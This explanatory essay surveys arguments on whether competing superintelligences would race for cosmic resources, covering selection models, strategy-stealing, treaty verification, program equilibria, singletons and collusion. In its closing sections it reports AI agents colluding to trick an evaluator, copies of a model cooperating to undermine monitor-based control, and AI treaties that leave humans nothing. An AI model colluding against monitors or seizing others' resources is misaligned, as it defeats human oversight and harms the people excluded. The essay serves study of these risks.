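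Such things are possible today because we are, in the biological sense, badly adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human children also take many years to grow up, which has helped the economy grow faster than the population. Software can copy itself almost instantly, and each copy is already an adult. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. Even if they spread into space at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained new resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Between day 1 and day 100, that rate would rise 10,000-fold, while a population that doubled every day would grow by a factor of about 6 × 10^29. Without limits on copying, each copy's share would soon fall close to the minimum it needs to keep running, and a copy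 at that minimum would have to use everything it had.

Some apparently useless behaviour survives competition because it advertises a hidden strength, just as only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail. AIs might play music or conspicuously leave resources alone for the same reason. Bostrom is sceptical because much of the display in nature is about attracting mates, which software doesn't need, and because an AI could prove its strength with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect it. Display can also be pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

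Agents that still enjoy life could lose this competition without dying out. If property rights hold, they might keep everything they own while their share of the total shrinks, because faster-growing agents claim the rest of the universe. Bostrom would count that as a disaster too, because those resources could have supported so many worthwhile lives. He also doubts that property rights would hold, since the more productive agents could rob the others or lobby for unfair laws. Even before anyone has lost anything, a power that expects to fall behind may give up pleasures that use up resources.

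Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to rule out either future, not that either will happen. The outcome of an all-out war is especially unclear, because joyful and joyless agents might fight on the same side, and some of the joyful ones could bargain for a permanent place in the winning alliance. He thinks only a singleton could reliably prevent both futures, but admits that a singleton might increase other risks.

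### The race for empty stars

The largest unclaimed resources are in space. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis expected selection there to favour restraint. He argued that the huge distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive the resulting crisis. But Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used an economic model to argue that selection at the frontier would favour haste.

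In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis for a while and then launches seeds, craft that can each found a new colony. Many don't survive the journey. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that no one has reached, so the first seed to land gets it. As long as the oases ahead are empty, the number of new colonies that a colony can expect to found is

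G = R / (C × A)

where R is the stock of resources available for launching seeds, C is the amount each seed takes, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. R increases the longer the colony waits.

In an invented example, oases are 10 light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. Patient colonists grow for 100 years and then launch 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive, so they advance 10 light years every 120 years. Hasty colonists grow for only 40 years and launch 100 seeds, of which one survives. They only replace themselves, but they advance 10 light years every 60 years. However numerous the patient colonists become, they keep arriving at oases that the hasty ones reached long ago.

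Hanson shows that at a stable frontier G must be exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of a colony's seeds founds another colony, however many it launches. If more than one did, some colonists could give up part of that surplus to go faster, and their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else.

The founders' values hardly matter if their descendants vary enough. After enough generations, the colonists still at the front are those who do whatever it takes to stay there. Colonists who fall behind but keep the same preferences use what they have to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the frontier would therefore take resources quickly but leave many behind. Projects that take too long to yield a benefit, such as collecting most of a star's light,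 might not interest anyone in the first wave. A slower wave could collect what was left, but at 79% of the first wave's speed it would have covered only about half as much space, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

Selection needs many generations to have this effect. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists settle over short distances, which takes many generations, whereas long-range colonisation takes only a few. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough matter and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, the launchers' values would face little selection as they spread between galaxies, though each probe's descendants would still have to spread from star to star within its galaxy. In later work, Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants at the frontier are rapacious or gentle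 depends on how strongly they coordinate.

### Moloch, and two ways to lose

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, the blogger Scott Alexander describes destructive competitions that he calls *multipolar traps*. In these traps, someone can get ahead by sacrificing a value that everyone shares. Alexander argues that once one competitor does so, the others must follow or be replaced by less scrupulous competitors. Examples include arms races and repeated tax cuts by governments trying to attract each other's businesses.

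Suppose ten AIs each own 100 processors and use 10 of them to compose music, which they all value. One AI switches its music processors to growth, and the rest copy it to avoid falling behind. Each AI still has a tenth of the total, but none of them composes music anymore.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", complains that Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish clearly enough between two problems. The ten AIs are in *negative-sum competition*, which leaves every party worse off than some available agreement would. All of them would welcome a treaty that reserved ten processors each for music, though they may not trust each other enough to sign it. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, partly because better technology may make coordination easier.

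Now suppose that one of the ten values growth for its own sake and never cared about music. It outgrows the others because of what it values, and it has no reason to sign a treaty that would slow it down. Carlsmith thinks this is the harder problem, because treaties, the ordinary solution to negative-sum competition, don't solve it.

Carlsmith worries that AIs working for good values might lose to equally capable AIs working for worse ones. He is not asking whether humans could still do useful work, because AIs might do all the work while human values direct it. Similarly, a parent who can't fight can hire a security guard to protect their children, and the guard's labour serves the parent's values.

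### Copying a rival's strategy

There is a general argument that restrained superintelligences wouldn't lose. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI that doesn't share their values controls the other 1%. We might hope that humans would then decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe. He cites a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. The humans could be divided into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, so the humans should have 99% between them.

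The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that agents with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power and so have no built-in disadvantage. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain two-player games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too. An AI that wants to plant gardens and an AI that wants to make paperclips both need energy, factories and defences first, so the gardener can copy the paperclip maker until it is time to use the resources.

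By this argument, the gardener can keep its share of the total, but the total can still shrink. If the two of them burn half the universe while racing for it, they still have equal shares of what remains. The gardener also loses its moderation, since an AI that copies a greedy rival becomes greedy through competition, however little it wanted at first. And it has to copy the rival very closely, because small differences in growth add up, as in the earlier example of selection.

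Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with *locust-like values*, which prizes growth and consumption for their own sake. Such an agent might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The gardener and the paperclip maker can't copy this without destroying what they wanted the galaxy for, so they have a reason to agree to go slower. The locust has no such reason, because it wants to burn galaxies. If it also likes weapons, an agreement to limit those won't appeal to it either. Carlsmith later said he regretted the word "locust", which makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

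He lists several other ways in which good values might be a handicap:

- An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will do anything.
- The most effective strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An agent that hates these things loses something by copying it, while an indifferent rival loses nothing.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
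- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the resources that others spend on keeping their values stable.
- It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.
- Less reflective or cautious agents may gain an advantage by acting sooner, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

Some of these would handicap bad agents too, since a paperclip maker may also care a great deal about what its successors value. Carlsmith admits it is a bit of a cheat to choose the most dangerous rival from all possible ones, and a real competition might never produce a pure locust. There may not even be a single ranking of competitors, because the winner can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. But a rival can cause trouble without being a pure locust. An agent that has long wanted power as a means may come to value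 it for its own sake, and if that gives it a slight advantage, selection will favour the next small step in the same direction.

Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. The locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence to compete with each other, and they would be conscious if every sufficiently intelligent and self-reflective mind is. They might also be as varied as living species. But he still thinks such a world could plausibly be really bad, so we shouldn't simply let it happen.

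### What is a 1% advantage worth?

How much a locust gains from its extra speed depends on how far it can expand. As a simplified example, suppose two civilisations start a distance D apart and one always expands 1% faster than the other. Suppose also that the universe itself isn't expanding, and that each point in space goes to whichever civilisation could reach it first in a straight line.

The slower civilisation gets the points that are more than 1.01 times as far from its rival's home as from its own. These points form a ball with a radius of

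1.01D / (1.01² − 1) ≈ 50D

The slower civilisation's home lies inside the ball, near the side facing its rival. Its territory extends about 0.5D towards the rival and about 100D in the opposite direction.

If both civilisations can reach everything within a certain distance of the midpoint between them, and nothing beyond it, the slower one ends up with the following share:

| Radius of reachable space | Slower civilisation's share |
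| --- | --- |
| D | 49% |
| 10D | 46% |
| 100D | 13% |
| 1,000D | 0.01% |

The ball stays the same size however much space there is to divide. The faster civilisation's advantage therefore matters little if reachable space is much smaller than the ball, but determines who gets almost all of the space if it is much larger.

Because the universe is expanding, colonists could reach only galaxies within some billions of light years, say 10 billion. If the civilisations started a billion light years apart, the slower one would still get 46%. If they started ten light years apart, the slower one's territory would be a ball with a radius of about 500 light years, which is a small part of one galaxy. Rival AIs from the same planet would start much closer together, so a lasting disadvantage of 1% would leave the slower one with practically nothing.

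The illustration exaggerates the gains from speed in some ways. To reach the space behind the ball, the faster side's probes would have to fly through the slower civilisation's territory or go around it. Physics also limits the advantage, because nothing can fly 1% faster than a ship already travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light. But differences in how long colonists stop to build new probes could still add up.

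### Racing first and stopping later

A patient agent might not have to accept a disadvantage anywhere near 1%. It can expand as fast as possible now and put off everything else it wants until there are no more stars to claim. Its probes only have to carry an extra instruction to switch to its other goals at that point, which takes up almost no room next to the fuel, factory designs and star charts that every probe needs. If the instruction slows the probes by one part in a trillion, the patient agent will be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time a locust has travelled 10 billion light years. If the two started ten light years apart, the region that the slower one reached first would be a ball with a radius of about 5 trillion light years. That is much farther than anyone can reach, so they would divide the universe almost equally.

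This is strategy-stealing on the largest scale, and it works because the reachable universe is finite. If there were always more empty stars ahead, the patient agent could never stop racing without giving up everything beyond that point. Since there is a limit, burning resources for speed becomes less useful as the last galaxies fill up, and the patient agent has no reason to burn the last galaxies at all.

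The resources both sides burned along the way are still gone, though, and the patient agent has to keep its purpose while behaving like a locust for billions of years. Random mutation may not be a serious problem, because computers can check their copies for errors far more reliably than cells can. But Bostrom points out that agents can also change by learning, growing or acquiring new abilities, and checking the original code for errors wouldn't prevent that.

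Distance makes it harder to keep successors faithful, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed in a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. A mind that stretched from here to Alpha Centauri would need years to complete one thought, so an AI that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor that thought for itself. If it expected the successor's values to drift too far from its own, it might decide not to send one, which would be real restraint. But an agent that didn't care about drift would send its probes anyway, and that is one of the advantages on Carlsmith's list.

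The patient strategy also preserves an agent's values better than its moderation. An AI that wanted most stars left wild would have to claim them before its rivals did, much as a conservation trust buys a forest to keep loggers out. Anyone in its path would find it hard to tell this AI from a greedy one. It could leave its stars unused afterwards only if guarding them took few resources.

### Is territory easier to hold than to take?

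A conflict is *defence-dominant* if holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Suppose a contented AI has 100 units of resources and an aggressive neighbour has 1,000. If an attacker needs 100 times the defender's forces to win, the contented AI is safe once it puts slightly more than 10 units into defence, and it can use the rest as it likes. If an attacker needs only twice the defender's forces, the contented AI isn't safe even if it puts all 100 units into defence.

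Strong defence would therefore let an AI ignore much of the competition around it, though not forever if its neighbour kept growing. Once the neighbour had 10,000 units, the contented AI would need everything it had for defence, even with a 100-to-1 defensive advantage. But the neighbour would have to bring all those forces together in one place, which might be very difficult across interstellar distances.

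Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people often tell him that space warfare is defence-dominant. One reader of his talk puts the probability at about 80% and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average. The calculation assumes that nearly all of that value is safe if defence has the advantage and nearly all of it is lost otherwise. The 80% is also a guess, and this reader still wants serious precautions while the question is open.

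The same reader mentions *vacuum decay*, a danger that strong borders wouldn't stop. In this hypothetical event, empty space collapses into a different state, and the collapse spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. If agents could trigger it on purpose, even one with very few resources might be able to destroy everyone, unless somebody policed every part of settled space.

Others have debated whether settling space would make conflict more or less dangerous. In Nautilus, Phil Torres used ideas from evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely, even with no aliens to fight. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. Nobody has experience of war between stars, so confidence in either direction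 seems premature. Rival superintelligences would probably meet first on Earth, where they would share networks, power stations and supply chains, and an AI that lost everything there would not benefit from how easy it is to defend a galaxy.

### Could competition make AIs more cooperative?

Millidge argues that our better values came from competition. People who worked together were stronger than people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and loyalty. Anger and envy also helped by making people punish cheats and resist anyone who grew too powerful. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideals such as justice and charity. He thinks that if harsh competition could produce creatures like us, something must be wrong with the claim that it always destroys what we value.

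He also doubts that one ruthless type would replace all the others. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they are hugely varied, partly because a type does worse once it becomes common, as hawks did among the doves. But plankton show neither kindness nor restraint, so variety can survive competition without either.

Cooperative values don't evolve everywhere. Millidge gives six conditions for them, and himself doubts that AIs would meet all six. They look roughly like this when applied to superintelligences:

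| Condition | Would it hold among superintelligences? |
| --- | --- |
| Many agents have roughly equal power | Perhaps, until one can defeat all the others together |
| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | Often, but less so if each wants one thing without limit |
| Cheating is possible, and agents need ways to prevent it | Perhaps not, if AIs can read each other's thoughts |
| Agents remember each other and meet repeatedly | Probably, unless one can eliminate another |
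| Agents can communicate well | Very likely, except across interstellar distances |
| Agents can't work out the best move every time | Doubtful |

The condition about power can hold even if one AI is stronger than any other, because that AI may still be vulnerable to a coalition. Millidge expects most of the interesting politics to happen in this situation. If most AIs started with decent values, they would have a strong reason to join forces against the occasional paperclip maker.

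Repeated dealings give agents something to lose by cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each per round. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, a cheater gets 3 points once and 1 point per round after that, so cooperating is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more. But if a betrayal destroys the other player and lets the cheater collect 3 points in every later round, cheating is better however long the game lasts. AIs with excellent memories and indefinite lifespans would therefore have strong reasons to deal fairly only with rivals they couldn't eliminate.

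Millidge thinks limited computing power encourages cooperation because it makes agents rely on rules such as "do not steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually turns out badly once other people respond, and finding the exceptions takes too much thought. A superintelligence might be able to find them, and would then cooperate only when it calculated that doing so was worthwhile. One reader of the talk replied that even ordinary people drop habits that stop being useful. As a child he relied on his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this was no longer useful to him. He thinks cooperation based on usefulness, whether from habit or fresh calculation, isn't real friendship.

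AIs might not need such values to get along. If they could inspect each other's code and thoughts, cheating might become nearly impossible, and they could keep cooperating without anything like a conscience. They could also merge. An AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power might join one that wants paperclips, forming a single agent that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Merging would end their rivalry but wouldn't reduce the amount of metal they wanted.

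Agents that cooperate in this way can still be very greedy towards outsiders, as the price-fixing cartels in the market experiments were on a small scale. Another reader compared societies of AIs with companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only companies would be dead. Someone who appears to be Millidge accepted in a reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs wouldn't have to include humans.

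## Could superintelligences agree to limit their expansion, or be made to?

If a race for resources would leave every superintelligence worse off, they all have a reason to agree not to race. But each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement, because there would be no police force to stop one that broke it. Human states have the same problem and often solve it badly. AIs might do better, because they could use some methods that human negotiators can't. Alternatively, a single authority might impose limits on all of them.

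### Keeping a promise without a ruler

Suppose two AIs agree to leave the stars between them alone. In each round, which might last a century, each AI either keeps the agreement or secretly expands. If both keep it, they get 3 points each, and if both expand, they get 1 each. If only one expands, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round each AI does better by expanding, whatever the other does.

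Now suppose they expect to go on dealing with each other, and each will expand in every later round if it catches the other cheating. Let d be the weight an AI gives to the next round compared with the present one. An AI has a low d if it is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Over all the rounds, the AI gets

Keeping the agreement: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Cheating: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

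The two totals are equal when d is 0.5, and keeping the agreement is better when d is higher. When d is 0.9, for instance, keeping it is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14.

This assumes that the victim notices immediately. If cheating goes unnoticed for ten rounds, the cheat gets 5 points in each of those rounds and 1 point in each round afterwards. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating only if d^10 is at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.93. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a hundred rounds, d must be at least 0.993.

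An AI that expected to exist for millions of years might easily give the next century that much weight, so even long delays look tolerable in this game. But real expansion builds on itself, while the game's points stay the same however long the cheating lasts. If secret expansion made an AI 10% stronger each round, it would be 2.6 times as strong after ten rounds, and its partner's threat to retaliate might no longer deter it. Verification therefore has to be fast compared with growth, however patient the parties are.

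Inspectors don't have to catch every violation immediately. If a cheat has a 10% chance of exposure in each round, a weight of about 0.91 is enough. False alarms may do more damage than slow detection. If inspectors have a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation in each round, an agreement that ends at the first report has only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred rounds. Penalties that start small and increase with the offence, as in Ostrom's design principles, would make such mistakes less harmful.

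Retaliation also deters strong parties less than weak ones. If the stronger AI would get 2 points a round after the agreement collapsed, rather than 1, it would need a weight of at least 0.67 to keep the agreement. If it would get 2.9 points, it would need 0.95, and if it would get 3, it would have nothing to lose by cheating. Even a weak AI might have nothing to lose if it had locust-like values, because it would enjoy the race that was supposed to punish it.

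Patience and good inspectors make an agreement possible but don't guarantee one. If each AI expects the other to expand in every round, each does best by expanding too. The AIs may also disagree about terms. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that there may be several reasonable ways to divide a resource, and that agents who insist on different ones can end up fighting over it.

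### Programs that read each other

Unlike a human negotiator, an AI might be able to prove what it will do next year, by letting the other side read the program that will make the decision.

In the simplest version, each AI submits a program to act for it, and each program reads the other before acting. Suppose both submit the same program, with the rule "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the agreement; otherwise, expand." Both programs keep the agreement, and each AI gets 3 points. If one AI had submitted different code, the other's program would have expanded, leaving the first AI with at most 1 point. So neither gains by switching, and the agreement holds even in a single round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea back to work from 1984. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied such games in 2004, called a pair of programs that neither side would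 want to replace a *program equilibrium*.

This version breaks easily, because two equally peaceful programs that differed only by a blank line would fail to recognise each other, and both would expand. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that avoid this problem by looking for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it.

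DupocBot cooperates with its own copy. This looks circular, because it will cooperate only if it first proves that it will cooperate, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains how it can. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that the two copies cooperate. A proof would make it true, because both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to programs that can search for proofs only up to a limit.

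Duclaux and colleagues also analysed a game between DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the points above, DupocBot would win 5–0.

All of this depends on how much of each other the programs can read. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are the same as if the programs couldn't read each other at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. Their example is a program that can only be tested from outside. Its owner can change how it behaves in any situation the tests don't cover, so tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish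 them from real interactions.

Reading the code may not help much either. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* notes that if future AIs are scaled-up versions of current machine-learning systems, their own code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us. Even code that people can read can mislead them. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards malicious programs that look innocent, asked for software to check whether objects were real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked sound but could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material, which would let a country get credit for dismantling fake weapons. AIs are starting to write programs for games like these, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among those that language models came up with.

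Reading an AI's code shows what that copy will do, but it also can't show whether the AI or a dishonest owner has hidden other copies elsewhere. Suppose a treaty limits each AI to 1,000 processors, and one AI keeps a secret copy on ten more. If the copy could double its processors every month, it would have 1,280 after seven months, so an annual inspection might come too late. Expansion on that scale would be easier to detect than a change in an AI's intentions, because it needs chips, electricity and cooling. It may therefore be more practical to base a treaty on counting power stations than on certifying intentions.

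### Deposits and treaty machines

Assadi uses war to explain why even rational parties may not take a good bargain. Two countries dispute some resources and agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and a war would destroy 20 of them. By fighting, the first country can expect 48 units on average and the second 32. Both would do better to divide the resources 60–40 without a war. But the first country's new resources will make it stronger, and it may then demand more. If the second country expects to end up with fewer than 32 units, it would do better to fight now.

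The countries may also disagree about their chances, since each has a reason to hide its strengths and weaknesses. The United States, for example, can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing something that would help an attacker. Assadi suggests that cryptography might help, through *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

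The parties could make their promises binding by each leaving a deposit that they would lose if they cheated. In the game above, a deposit of slightly more than 2 points would be enough even in a single round, because a cheat would then end up with less than the 3 points it gets for honesty. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the deposit would have to exceed 20 points. An AI that could gain a galaxy by cheating would have to deposit something worth at least a galaxy to it, and somebody would have to hold the deposit without stealing it or letting it be stolen.

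Assadi also discusses *treaty bots*, machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement. Such a machine could hold the deposits or destroy any probe that crossed an agreed border. But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged the design, a requirement that the nuclear inspection software failed to meet. A treaty bot would also have to be strong enough to defeat either of its makers, which would make it something close to their ruler.

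Hammond and colleagues note that agents can use binding commitments to make threats as well as to resist them. An AI that can irrevocably commit to keeping a treaty can also irrevocably commit to wrecking a galaxy unless its neighbour meets its demands.

### Merging goals by bargain

Millidge suggests that two AIs could merge instead of policing each other. The merged AI would pursue both of their goals, weighted by the bargaining power each had. If the merger were complete, there would be no separate rival who could break the agreement.

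How the merged AI divides its resources depends on whether the original AIs' goals have diminishing returns. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips has 60% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 40%. If each extra paperclip or staple adds as much value as the last, a unit of metal is worth 0.6 as paperclips and 0.4 as staples, so the merged AI makes only paperclips. To get any staples, the second AI would have to insist on a fixed share of the metal. But if every doubling of either product adds the same amount of value, the merged AI does best to use 60% of the metal for paperclips and 40% for staples.

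Now suppose the weaker AI wants stars left wild instead of staples, and each doubling of the number of wild stars also adds the same amount of value. The merged AI would then leave 40% of the stars alone. A merger can produce restraint, but only as much as the parties that want it can bargain for.

An AI that expects to defeat its rivals has little reason to merge with them and accept a 60% share, and one that does merge might secretly keep a copy outside. Millidge also worries about what he calls "mind cancer", in which parts of a merged mind start reproducing for their own benefit. If the merged mind could prevent this, it might attract more and more members. Millidge thinks this might end with a single mind, or singleton.

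### Escaping a future that nobody chose

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so there were more of them when the two groups fought. Hunter-gatherers eventually had to move, die or start farming, so farming spread without anyone choosing it for humanity.

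He examines three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but harmful. Many powers could also coordinate without one. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and monitored the system themselves. Countries have likewise cooperated, without a world government, to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finally, if defence gained a strong advantage over attack, communities could ignore their competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

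If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one of these conditions holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 50% chance that coordination will fail if none does, and a 50% chance that defence will be too weak if both fail. Those estimates imply at least a 15% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the possibility that humanity dies out first.

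Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. That may be slightly too strong, because the minimum probability falls below 1% for someone who is about 79% confident that each condition will hold if the earlier ones fail. But the probability could be higher than this minimum, since a world government could exist and still fail to control competition, or it could collapse. Assadi notes that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can still support life.

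An agreement may also gradually turn into a government. International bodies today mostly can't use force against a country that defies them, so they rely on weaker incentives, such as aid or access to markets. Assadi argues that if they could enforce their decisions directly, they would amount to a world government. An agreement among superintelligences would likewise become a government if it could punish any member, however strong.

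### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers two ways to stop competition from eliminating what we value. The first is to prevent ruthless agents from appearing. But even perfectly copied agents can change as they learn, so a society might have to ban all experiments and reorganisation to prevent such changes. Even this ban would fail if some of the original agents were already ruthless.

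Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. An authority could tax behaviour it wanted to discourage and subsidise behaviour it wanted to encourage. He thinks a tax would be less wasteful than a ban, because ruthlessly efficient agents may be very useful in some jobs. To limit greed, the authority might tax each new data centre and pay AIs to leave resources unused. It could set the tax high enough that restrained AIs grew at least as fast as greedy ones.

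Bostrom argues that a local authority couldn't keep taxing expansion, because selection would then act on the authorities themselves. An authority that taxed expansion would fall behind one that didn't, and it might drop the tax long before its rival overran it. A singleton could keep the tax indefinitely because it has no rival that could outgrow it.

It would still have to enforce its laws on colonists light years away. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey those laws, including a law requiring them to build the same desire into any successors. He adds that safety standards should rise as technology improves. Suppose that each generation in a line of successors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the desire. After 1,000 generations, there is a 63% chance that the line has lost it. If the risk halves with each generation instead, the total chance never reaches 0.2%.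 But if the number of colonists also doubles each generation, the expected number who newly lose the desire stays the same from one generation to the next. The risk would have to more than halve each generation for that number to fall.

A singleton could also postpone settling space until it could control its colonists, which competing powers couldn't safely do.

Even without rivals, a singleton might not choose restraint, because it could still want or need resources. Its power to tax expansion would be useful only if its goals gave it a reason to use it.

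### The dangers of central control

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need much control over competition, at least competition involving power-maximising agents. But he finds the possible measures frightening, since they could include limits on reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military strength. He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

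People who call for central control tend to imagine it in wise hands, and Carlsmith warns that they may not get that. The worst case is permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that under a totalitarian world state, nobody, including the rulers, could look abroad and see that life could be better. The state could stagnate scientifically and economically without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, since banning all change is simpler than working out which changes threaten the regime.

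A well-meaning singleton could also stagnate. Carlsmith fears that it might become incompetent and impose the same way of life everywhere, much as guilds and monopolies can keep out anyone with a better idea. Assadi cites Hanson's related worry that a world government might slowly decay, as ageing organisms and old computer programs do, because no competitor would replace it.

Mistakes are also more dangerous if everyone has to live with them. Suppose any ruling power has a 10% chance of making a disastrous, permanent error about what is good. A singleton then has a 10% chance of ruining everything. If ten equal powers rule separately and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes such an error, but practically no chance that all ten do. The average loss is a tenth of the total in both cases, but with ten powers, those that haven't yet made the error can learn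 from those that have. This advantage disappears if competition forces all ten to make the same mistake, as it might if they all had to give up music to keep pace with each other.

Carlsmith also doubts whether such control is feasible. Selection happens at many levels, so even a singleton without rivals would contain departments, programs and ideas that compete for influence. An agency it set up to catch power-seekers might itself come to value power. Preventing every such change would take extraordinary foresight, and the singleton might have to forbid learning and growth that it would otherwise welcome.

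Narrower control might reduce these dangers. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every value system except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if few kinds of values were dangerous, but warned that other values might also have a competitive advantage. There is also no sharp line between wanting power as a means and wanting it for its own sake. Even a narrow ban might require inspecting the inside of every new AI, and a government able to do that could easily look for other things too.

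A singleton also has no control over alien civilisations. If it limited its own expansion and then met aliens that had spent millions of years maximising their power, it would probably lose. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we will never meet aliens.

### Agreement at whose expense?

AIs could agree to limit what they take from each other but not what they take from anyone else. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which agents cooperate when we don't want them to. Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense.

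Collusion doesn't require much intelligence or any intention to break the rules. In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in duopolies, where two sellers share a market. Algorithms can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers never wanted them to.

AIs might not need to communicate to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. If AIs accept it, thousands of copies of one model could act together without making a deal. They would not have this reason to cooperate with humans, who think quite differently.

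This would also weaken some of the methods proposed for controlling AIs. In several, one AI criticises or monitors another and reports bad behaviour to humans, which works only if the AIs don't cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others. The agents were working together to trick the evaluator, and some even appeared to make sacrifices for the others.

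A treaty between superintelligences could be stable, fair to its members and easy to verify, and still be terrible for everyone else. Suppose two superintelligences each hold 45 units of resources and humans hold the remaining 10. A war would destroy much of what the AIs have, so they sign a treaty that gives them 50 units each. Both AIs gain, and humans are left with nothing. Humans would keep their share only if at least one of the AIs cared about them, or if humans had something to bargain with.

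Designers also face a trade-off in deciding how much AIs should know about each other. In computer experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that when programs were more transparent to each other, more cooperation could be stable and selection produced more of it. This is encouraging for a treaty to limit expansion. But the researchers used cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, so they take the result as a reason to control what AIs can learn about each other. The access that would let two superintelligences verify each other's restraint could also help them agree to divide up resources that belong to others.
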